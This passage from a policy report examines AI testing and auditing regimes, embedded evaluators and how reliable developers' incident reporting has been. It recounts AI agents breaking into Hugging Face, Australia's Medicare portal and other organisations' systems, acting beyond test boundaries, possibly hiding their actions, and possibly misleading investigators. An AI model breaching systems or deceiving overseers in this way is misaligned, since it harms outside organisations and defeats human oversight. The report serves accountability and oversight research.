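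Companies can benefit from a competent public tester, partly because it can build trust in their products. When Microsoft signed its agreement with CAISI, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A bank choosing an AI model has more reason to believe a favourable result from a government laboratory than one from the seller. Brookings similarly argues that customers may stay away if companies rush out models without adequate review.

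The developer also gets skilled people trying to break its product before criminals do. Some of these testers know things about the threat that the developer's own staff are not allowed to know. Public testing could also reduce legal uncertainty. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that guidance from the institutes could form the basis of "safe harbours", which would define reasonable behaviour and give some protection to companies that follow it. The institutes could also hurt a company in court by finding that a model's catastrophic risks clearly outweighed its usefulness. A careful company has more reason to support testing if its rivals must go through it too, because it then loses less by taking the time.

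However, a tester can provide these benefits without having any power over the company. AISI and CAISI can improve a model and its maker's reputation, but neither can stop a release. So a developer can sincerely want a better-funded CAISI and still oppose giving it a veto.

### Which tests belong to the state

Even a well-funded institute could not do every check itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers the most developed academic argument about which checks the institute should do. It compares nine existing auditing systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms.

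The researchers divided each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. From these differences, Stein and colleagues derived three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Assess how critical the audit is. This depends on how badly a failure could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that the state appoints.
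2. Consider efficiency. Find out who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Where there are many audits and little sensitive information, private firms may cope better.
3. Choose the auditor that fits. The options are the developer's own staff, a firm that the developer selects, a publicly appointed specialist or the public body itself.

For frontier AI, this gives the state a direct role in tests that concern critical risks such as national security, involve sensitive information and need deep access to the model. One example is a search for ways to get the model's help with a biological weapon. Deep access can mean "white-box" testing, which examines the model's internal workings, or "grey-box" testing, which falls between that and looking only at the model's answers. Private firms could audit a company's governance, most of its security and its performance on standard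 benchmarks, while officials accredited the auditors and penalised poor work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, though they call their figures rough.

Their evidence is weaker than their method makes it look. They rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors and averaged the results. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices both scored 1.43. For advanced AI they could give only a range, from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end is below the score for government contractors' cybersecurity and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity, so the scores alone don't establish that AI belongs with nuclear power and aviation. Some of the measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to estimate public concern. The researchers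 recorded who carries out audits but didn't measure how well the audits work, so the state's large role in aviation might owe as much to history as to good design.

Developers' uncertainty about biological weapons in 2025 and the attacks by AI agents in 2026 have made the upper part of that range more plausible. If the risks are severe and poorly understood, there is good reason to want government testers to do the most sensitive work.

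The state might not need to keep all of that work permanently. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies used their continued access to learn about the technology and write more standard guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the auditing. If AI follows the same path, governments will need their own testers most while the methods are unsettled. They could later hand routine tests to private auditors, as long as they kept enough expertise to notice a bad audit.

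## The case for independent private evaluators

Stein and colleagues found that in aviation and some other industries, private auditors gradually took over checks that officials had once done. Some people want AI oversight to start with that arrangement. The state would set the goals and decide who is competent to check whether they are met, and private or non-profit evaluators would do the technical work. Developers would no longer make the final judgment on their own models, and governments would not have to build a full testing laboratory.

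### From regulatory markets to audits

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out an early version of this idea. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Gillian Hadfield at the University of Toronto. They proposed that a government choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and require companies to buy the services of a private regulator. These regulators, which could be businesses or charities, would compete to find good ways of achieving the outcome, and the government would regulate them. Under self-regulation, by contrast, the industry sets its own goals.

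Clark and Hadfield thought governments were too slow and had too little money to keep up with AI on their own. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. A market for regulation might attract private money and talent to that work too. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that private regulators could use what scientists, lawyers and compliance staff learn on the job, and so avoid concentrating on the few risks politicians already discuss.

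Private regulation has a mixed record. Clark and Hadfield cited the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 as warnings. They were more hopeful about private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of legal services in Britain.

Companies that sell testing also argue for independent private evaluators. When the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, the company argued that governments would otherwise need a "costly and time-consuming" testing infrastructure of their own. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the institute and the company would develop tests together, and developers could have their models tested at Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. This arrangement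 may have saved officials work, but it also let developers withhold bad results from them.

The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors. It resembles financial auditing more than a market in regulation. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would see confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models and would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits.

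Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer might protect its public chatbot well but give an internal system much wider permissions with fewer safeguards. It might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might secure its product but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditors tested.

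### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can mean anything from a three-week test to permanent inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, used remotely; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
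| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; logs, incident records and decisions; staff in several departments | Negligence; favourable results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in systems the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
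| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and premises, with inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and his co-authors recommend the limited level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They include the fourth because countries might one day need it to verify a treaty, such as one between the United States and China.

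At the limited level, auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot test. A clean report means they found no glaring problem in one system over a few weeks. At the moderate level, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. A minister who hears that a developer has passed an audit therefore needs to ask at which level. The White House Accord does not specify a level.

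### What the law requires

Illinois has imposed the most direct audit requirement so far. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an audit every year from 2028. The yearly audits create steady demand for auditors, and the 2028 start gives them time to prepare.

California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. AB 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote, began as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with the state. Such rules can help a customer or an official tell a serious auditor from a bad one, but an approved auditor still needs a developer to give it access.

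The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine government oversight with private evaluation at federal level. CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organisations", and frontier developers would have to use one as their auditor. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a developer could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The bill also has poor prospects in the current Congress, because it would override state laws more broadly than most Democrats accept.

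Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a stricter system than any of these. In a June 2026 essay, he argued that frontier models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test every such model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. These private evaluators would supply the evidence, but a government agency would decide whether the risk was acceptable and could block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

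### Six days at OpenAI

None of these duties applied in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation anyway. It brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. Their report shows in detail how much outsiders can learn when the company under investigation sets the terms.

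In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded four questions that a government would want answered: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, whether the company was investigating it properly, and whether its planned fixes would help.

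The investigators planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. After six days, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good auditing practice, and it was possible only because OpenAI agreed to share more data.

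The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had locked away even from its own researchers. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. An official team with six days and the same tools would have had this problem too.

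METR took no payment, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators could tell readers whether a cut mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that, while drafting the report and negotiating the cuts, they had worried that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their judgement calls. They stood by their findings, but the admission shows that an evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on a company for future invitations.

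Routine tests can come with tighter conditions. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed replacing such visits with embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with continuing access, roughly equal to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, and they could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

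Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI's first negotiations with evaluators as saying that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Within days, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

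More than 200 researchers signed a public letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The letter also opposed giving the job to firms with other significant business at the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Accenture has a great deal to lose if its relationship with Anthropic sours, though Faculty may still do excellent work. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

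OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected their terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
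| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

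The terms protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a cut affects its conclusions, which at least lets readers know where the gaps are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

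But this is well short of an employee's access. OpenAI often approves the members of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

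Employees may also hesitate to talk. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals would have reason to be careful in an interview.

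Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. An evaluator inside OpenAI would be most useful for checking this, since outsiders can hardly do it. Under the published terms, officials will also see the public reports only when everyone else does, unless OpenAI or an assessor chooses to tell them more.

### The company chooses, pays and can dismiss

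All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The developer selects the evaluator, often pays it, decides what it can see, and need not invite it again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator can please the developer without lying, by leaving an awkward question out of the scope or accepting milder wording in the summary.

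The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, in western India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that compared this system with a reformed one. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people re-check some of the measurements. The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors.

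Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The reform made them more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as complying. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which is the most important result because it shows that honest audits can change what companies do as well as what regulators read. The reform combined several changes, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

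The incentive to please a client is probably stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had many plants, so an auditor who lost one as a client could look for another. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that loses one loses much of its potential work. If developers also barred evaluators from working for two of them at once, each evaluator would depend on a single client.

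Central payment would be the easiest part of the reform to copy. Even a $1 million audit would be a small expense for a frontier developer, and a public body could collect the money from a few companies without much trouble. At the third assurance level, Brundage and his co-authors would require somebody other than the developer to pay. At lower levels they propose weaker protections, such as published terms, waiting periods before an auditor can take a job at a developer, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client.

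Random assignment would be much harder. METR and Apollo specialise in different dangers, so they are not interchangeable, and a developer could easily anticipate the result of a draw among two or three qualified teams. A public body could instead choose the evaluator from a short list and rotate it every few years. This would require a law granting a right of entry, because a company could otherwise turn away an evaluator it did not choose.

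Re-checking an AI evaluation is harder than comparing a pollution reading with a legal limit, because the science is less developed and two careful teams can test the same model and get different results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. "It's a mess," she said. A second team could still repeat some of the tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available, and could check whether the evaluator reported its results faithfully. Judging whether the evaluator asked the right questions would take more expertise.

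Evaluators can also be careless. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the boundaries of the tests at two of its external testing partners. Someone therefore has to check both that evaluators are independent and that they can contain the models they test.

### How much expertise the state would still need

Private evaluators would reduce the number of tests that officials have to run, but governments would still need officials who understand the tests. Under a licensing scheme, those officials would also have to decide which evaluators are competent, choose the required assurance level, notice poor audits, and advise ministers on what a worrying result means. Evaluators without security clearances could not do much of the classified work.

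Proponents of such schemes mostly accept this. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American company accounts. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. At the highest assurance level, Brundage and his co-authors think the government itself would probably have to take part, for enforcement and access to national security information. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, ten times its current annual appropriation, and put the centre in charge of licensing private auditors.

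Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI help build a private industry of AI evaluators. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, so new firms would not have to write their own. AISI could also help set requirements for firms that test AI for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that met them. This would take AISI beyond its present remit and need a political decision. It would also need the same technical staff who now test frontier models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them.

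A state that relied mainly on private evaluators would probably need fewer testers than one that tested every model itself. But it would still need some who were skilled enough to repeat an audit, and they would have to test models regularly to keep that skill. Otherwise officials would have to trust the evaluator's report much as they now trust the developer's.

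## How reliable developers' own safety information has been

All three approaches rely to some extent on what developers say about themselves. Even a government tester needs the company to tell it which unreleased models exist, and an auditor usually starts from the company's own records. When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the companies had to decide whom to tell and when.

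### Slow to notice and slow to tell

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew | Who brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI told the government; the Prime Minister told the public |
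| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent hacks the New South Wales government | Around the end of September | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI |

In another case, Google confirmed an incident involving its Gemini model only after a press report.

Hugging Face publicly announced the attack on its systems on 16 July. OpenAI found out only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026.

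Anthropic announced its three breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The breaches happened during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, and the earliest was in April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The Medicare breach is unusually well documented because a senator's request led the Australian government to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the events from these records. OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health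 insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack prompted the review, so OpenAI might otherwise have taken much longer. The company then waited at least another 29 days before telling the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to notice the breach sooner, but it could have emailed the government as soon as it knew.

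Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both explanations are plausible, and a hasty report can be wrong, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, which is roughly what Kwon said it would do in future.

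The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. Officials had rated it as low impact, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A duty to report incidents won't achieve much unless somebody in government is ready to receive the reports.

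29 days is slow compared with the legal deadlines in California, New York and the EU, the longest of which is 15 days. But these deadlines might not have applied. The breach injured nobody, so it may not meet California's definition of an incident, and California's law requires reports to the state's own emergency office, not to the government of Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery also does not make companies discover incidents sooner. It could even give them a small incentive not to look, since they only have to report the incidents they find.

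OpenAI now reports incidents faster. It monitors models in real time during training tests, which let it alert New South Wales within 48 hours. In September it said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Kwon said the company would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

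Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. It may well be right, but the inquiry had only Anthropic's own account of how thorough the search was.

Britain has no general duty to report such incidents either. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask which reporting requirements covered events like the Hugging Face attack, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British law, and pointed out that voluntary cooperation with AISI does not guarantee that companies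 will disclose incidents.

### Whether published tests support the conclusions

A company's claim that a model is safe enough to release is harder to check. The company has to choose a test that resembles the real danger, get the model to perform as well as it can, decide beforehand what score would be worrying, and show that the model scored lower. If a system card leaves out any of this, an official cannot tell whether the conclusion follows from the results.

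Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in his 2025 article, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The companies often reported high scores in biological and cyber tests, then concluded that the model was not too dangerous without explaining why. He also thought that they had not drawn out their models' full abilities in testing, and had published too little for outsiders to tell how much the tests had missed.

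He judged only what the companies had published, and they may have kept better arguments private. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise account of which steps in making a biological weapon a model can explain would help people trying to make one. Companies could still give such details to officials confidentially, as they do with the EU's AI Office.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it organised public documents and answers to a questionnaire into 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) a D or lower. In the July 2025 edition, only three of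 seven companies had reported substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm. One reviewer complained that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure.

These grades are the judgements of a small panel chosen by an organisation with strong views. They also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can improve its grade by documenting its work better without making its models safer. The two companies with the best grade were the ones whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in the following months. This does not prove they were more careless than the rest, since they may have run more agents or looked harder for incidents.

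Companies may also be publishing less than they used to. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some of the criteria. Information can also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety information until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment, which Google denied.

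Even an honest and complete system card can be wrong. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. The report adds that developers have incentives to withhold important information. Government testers face the evaluation gap too, so only the incentive to withhold information is specific to self-reporting.

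Four of the largest developers told British MPs in October 2026 that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they apply different thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to a summary by SCL, a British association for technology law.

### Promises that changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped this pledge in a rewrite of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

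Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It had hoped that its policy would encourage governments to adopt similar rules, but they had done less than it expected. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish more about its plans and reasoning, in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and regular Risk Reports.

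Anthropic's promise to pause no longer applies when its rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Competition is a serious argument for this exception, since the public may gain little if one company stops and three carry on. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. OpenAI had already added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

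Anthropic made the change openly, and officials may learn more from the new reports than they did from the old policy. California's SB 53 also permits such changes if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Officials can therefore rely on a framework to understand a developer's current policy, but should be careful about using it to predict future policy.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Anthropic could still delay development after dropping its pledge, but without the pledge governments had less idea in advance of when it would.

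### Bad news that companies volunteered

Developers have also disclosed facts that were bad for business. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest in its framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level. It restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A lower rating would have let OpenAI sell more of the model's capabilities.

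In late September, OpenAI held back the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he reasonably offers the decision as evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

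How much a developer's self-reporting shows about its reliability depends partly on whether someone else would have discovered the problem anyway. Astra's cyber skills would have been hard to hide once outside testers and customers had access to it, and a low rating might soon have embarrassed OpenAI. Some customers may also see a Critical rating as an advertisement. Outsiders could not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra in the same way, because OpenAI had not released it. But OpenAI had planned to release it in October and would have had to give some explanation for not doing so. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, two weeks before Duff Gordon cited it to MPs.

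The email to Australia is better evidence of honesty, despite the delay. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. By staying silent, the company would probably have avoided any consequences. Instead it faced a government task force and calls for legal action, and had to apologise in public.

The Medicare case shows that a developer will sometimes report a damaging fact that nobody else would have found. It cannot show how often developers do so, because any incident a company keeps hidden is missing from the evidence. A hundred notifications might cover nearly all the incidents at OpenAI or a small fraction of them. To find out, outsiders would have to search the same logs and check how many of the incidents they found had already been reported by the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did a similar check on a small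 scale, using a random sample to test whether OpenAI had given them the relevant transcripts, but only for one attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered a good deal of information in the second half of 2026, but only after an outsider had exposed a problem that they had missed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that it began because of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had made public. Anthropic searched its records for Australian cases for the same reason. Without a public incident, the companies might not have looked.

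### What employees can say

Employees are most likely to know what a company has left out of its safety information. LawAI, a research organisation, argues that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. It adds that whistleblowers are valuable even in thoroughly regulated industries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers.

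Two former OpenAI researchers told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026 that it had been hard to speak openly (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Daniel Kokotajlo said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler said there had been resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous". If they are right, officials who read OpenAI's publications at the time saw a selection that made the risks look smaller.

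Both men left in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that the company's culture may have changed since then. People who resign over safety are also not a random sample of staff, and they may remember the arguments they lost better than those they won. However, MPs heard from more than these two. According to SCL, former employees said commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

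The evidence about OpenAI's exit contracts is firmer. In 2024 Vox revealed that the company had made departing employees choose between signing an aggressive non-disparagement agreement and possibly losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. A former employee who criticised the company could therefore lose a large part of several years' pay. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit documents, though Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* noted at the time that it might still bind some former staff. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI workers then published an open letter asking companies to drop such agreements and create anonymous channels for reporting risks.

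Companies can also discourage people in other ways, and may do so without meaning to. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn, officially for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The three warn in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

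A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether OpenAI was right to do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives nevertheless asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

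Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that California's law does not require developers to give specifics in their assessments of catastrophic risk, or to update them after discovering a new danger. The responsibility for warning about imminent harm therefore falls on employees, but the law protects only those responsible for handling critical safety incidents, a vaguely defined group, and only when they warn about risks that meet its high threshold for a catastrophe. An engineer who discovers that an agent has broken into a foreign health system's statistics would have trouble knowing whether the law protects her.

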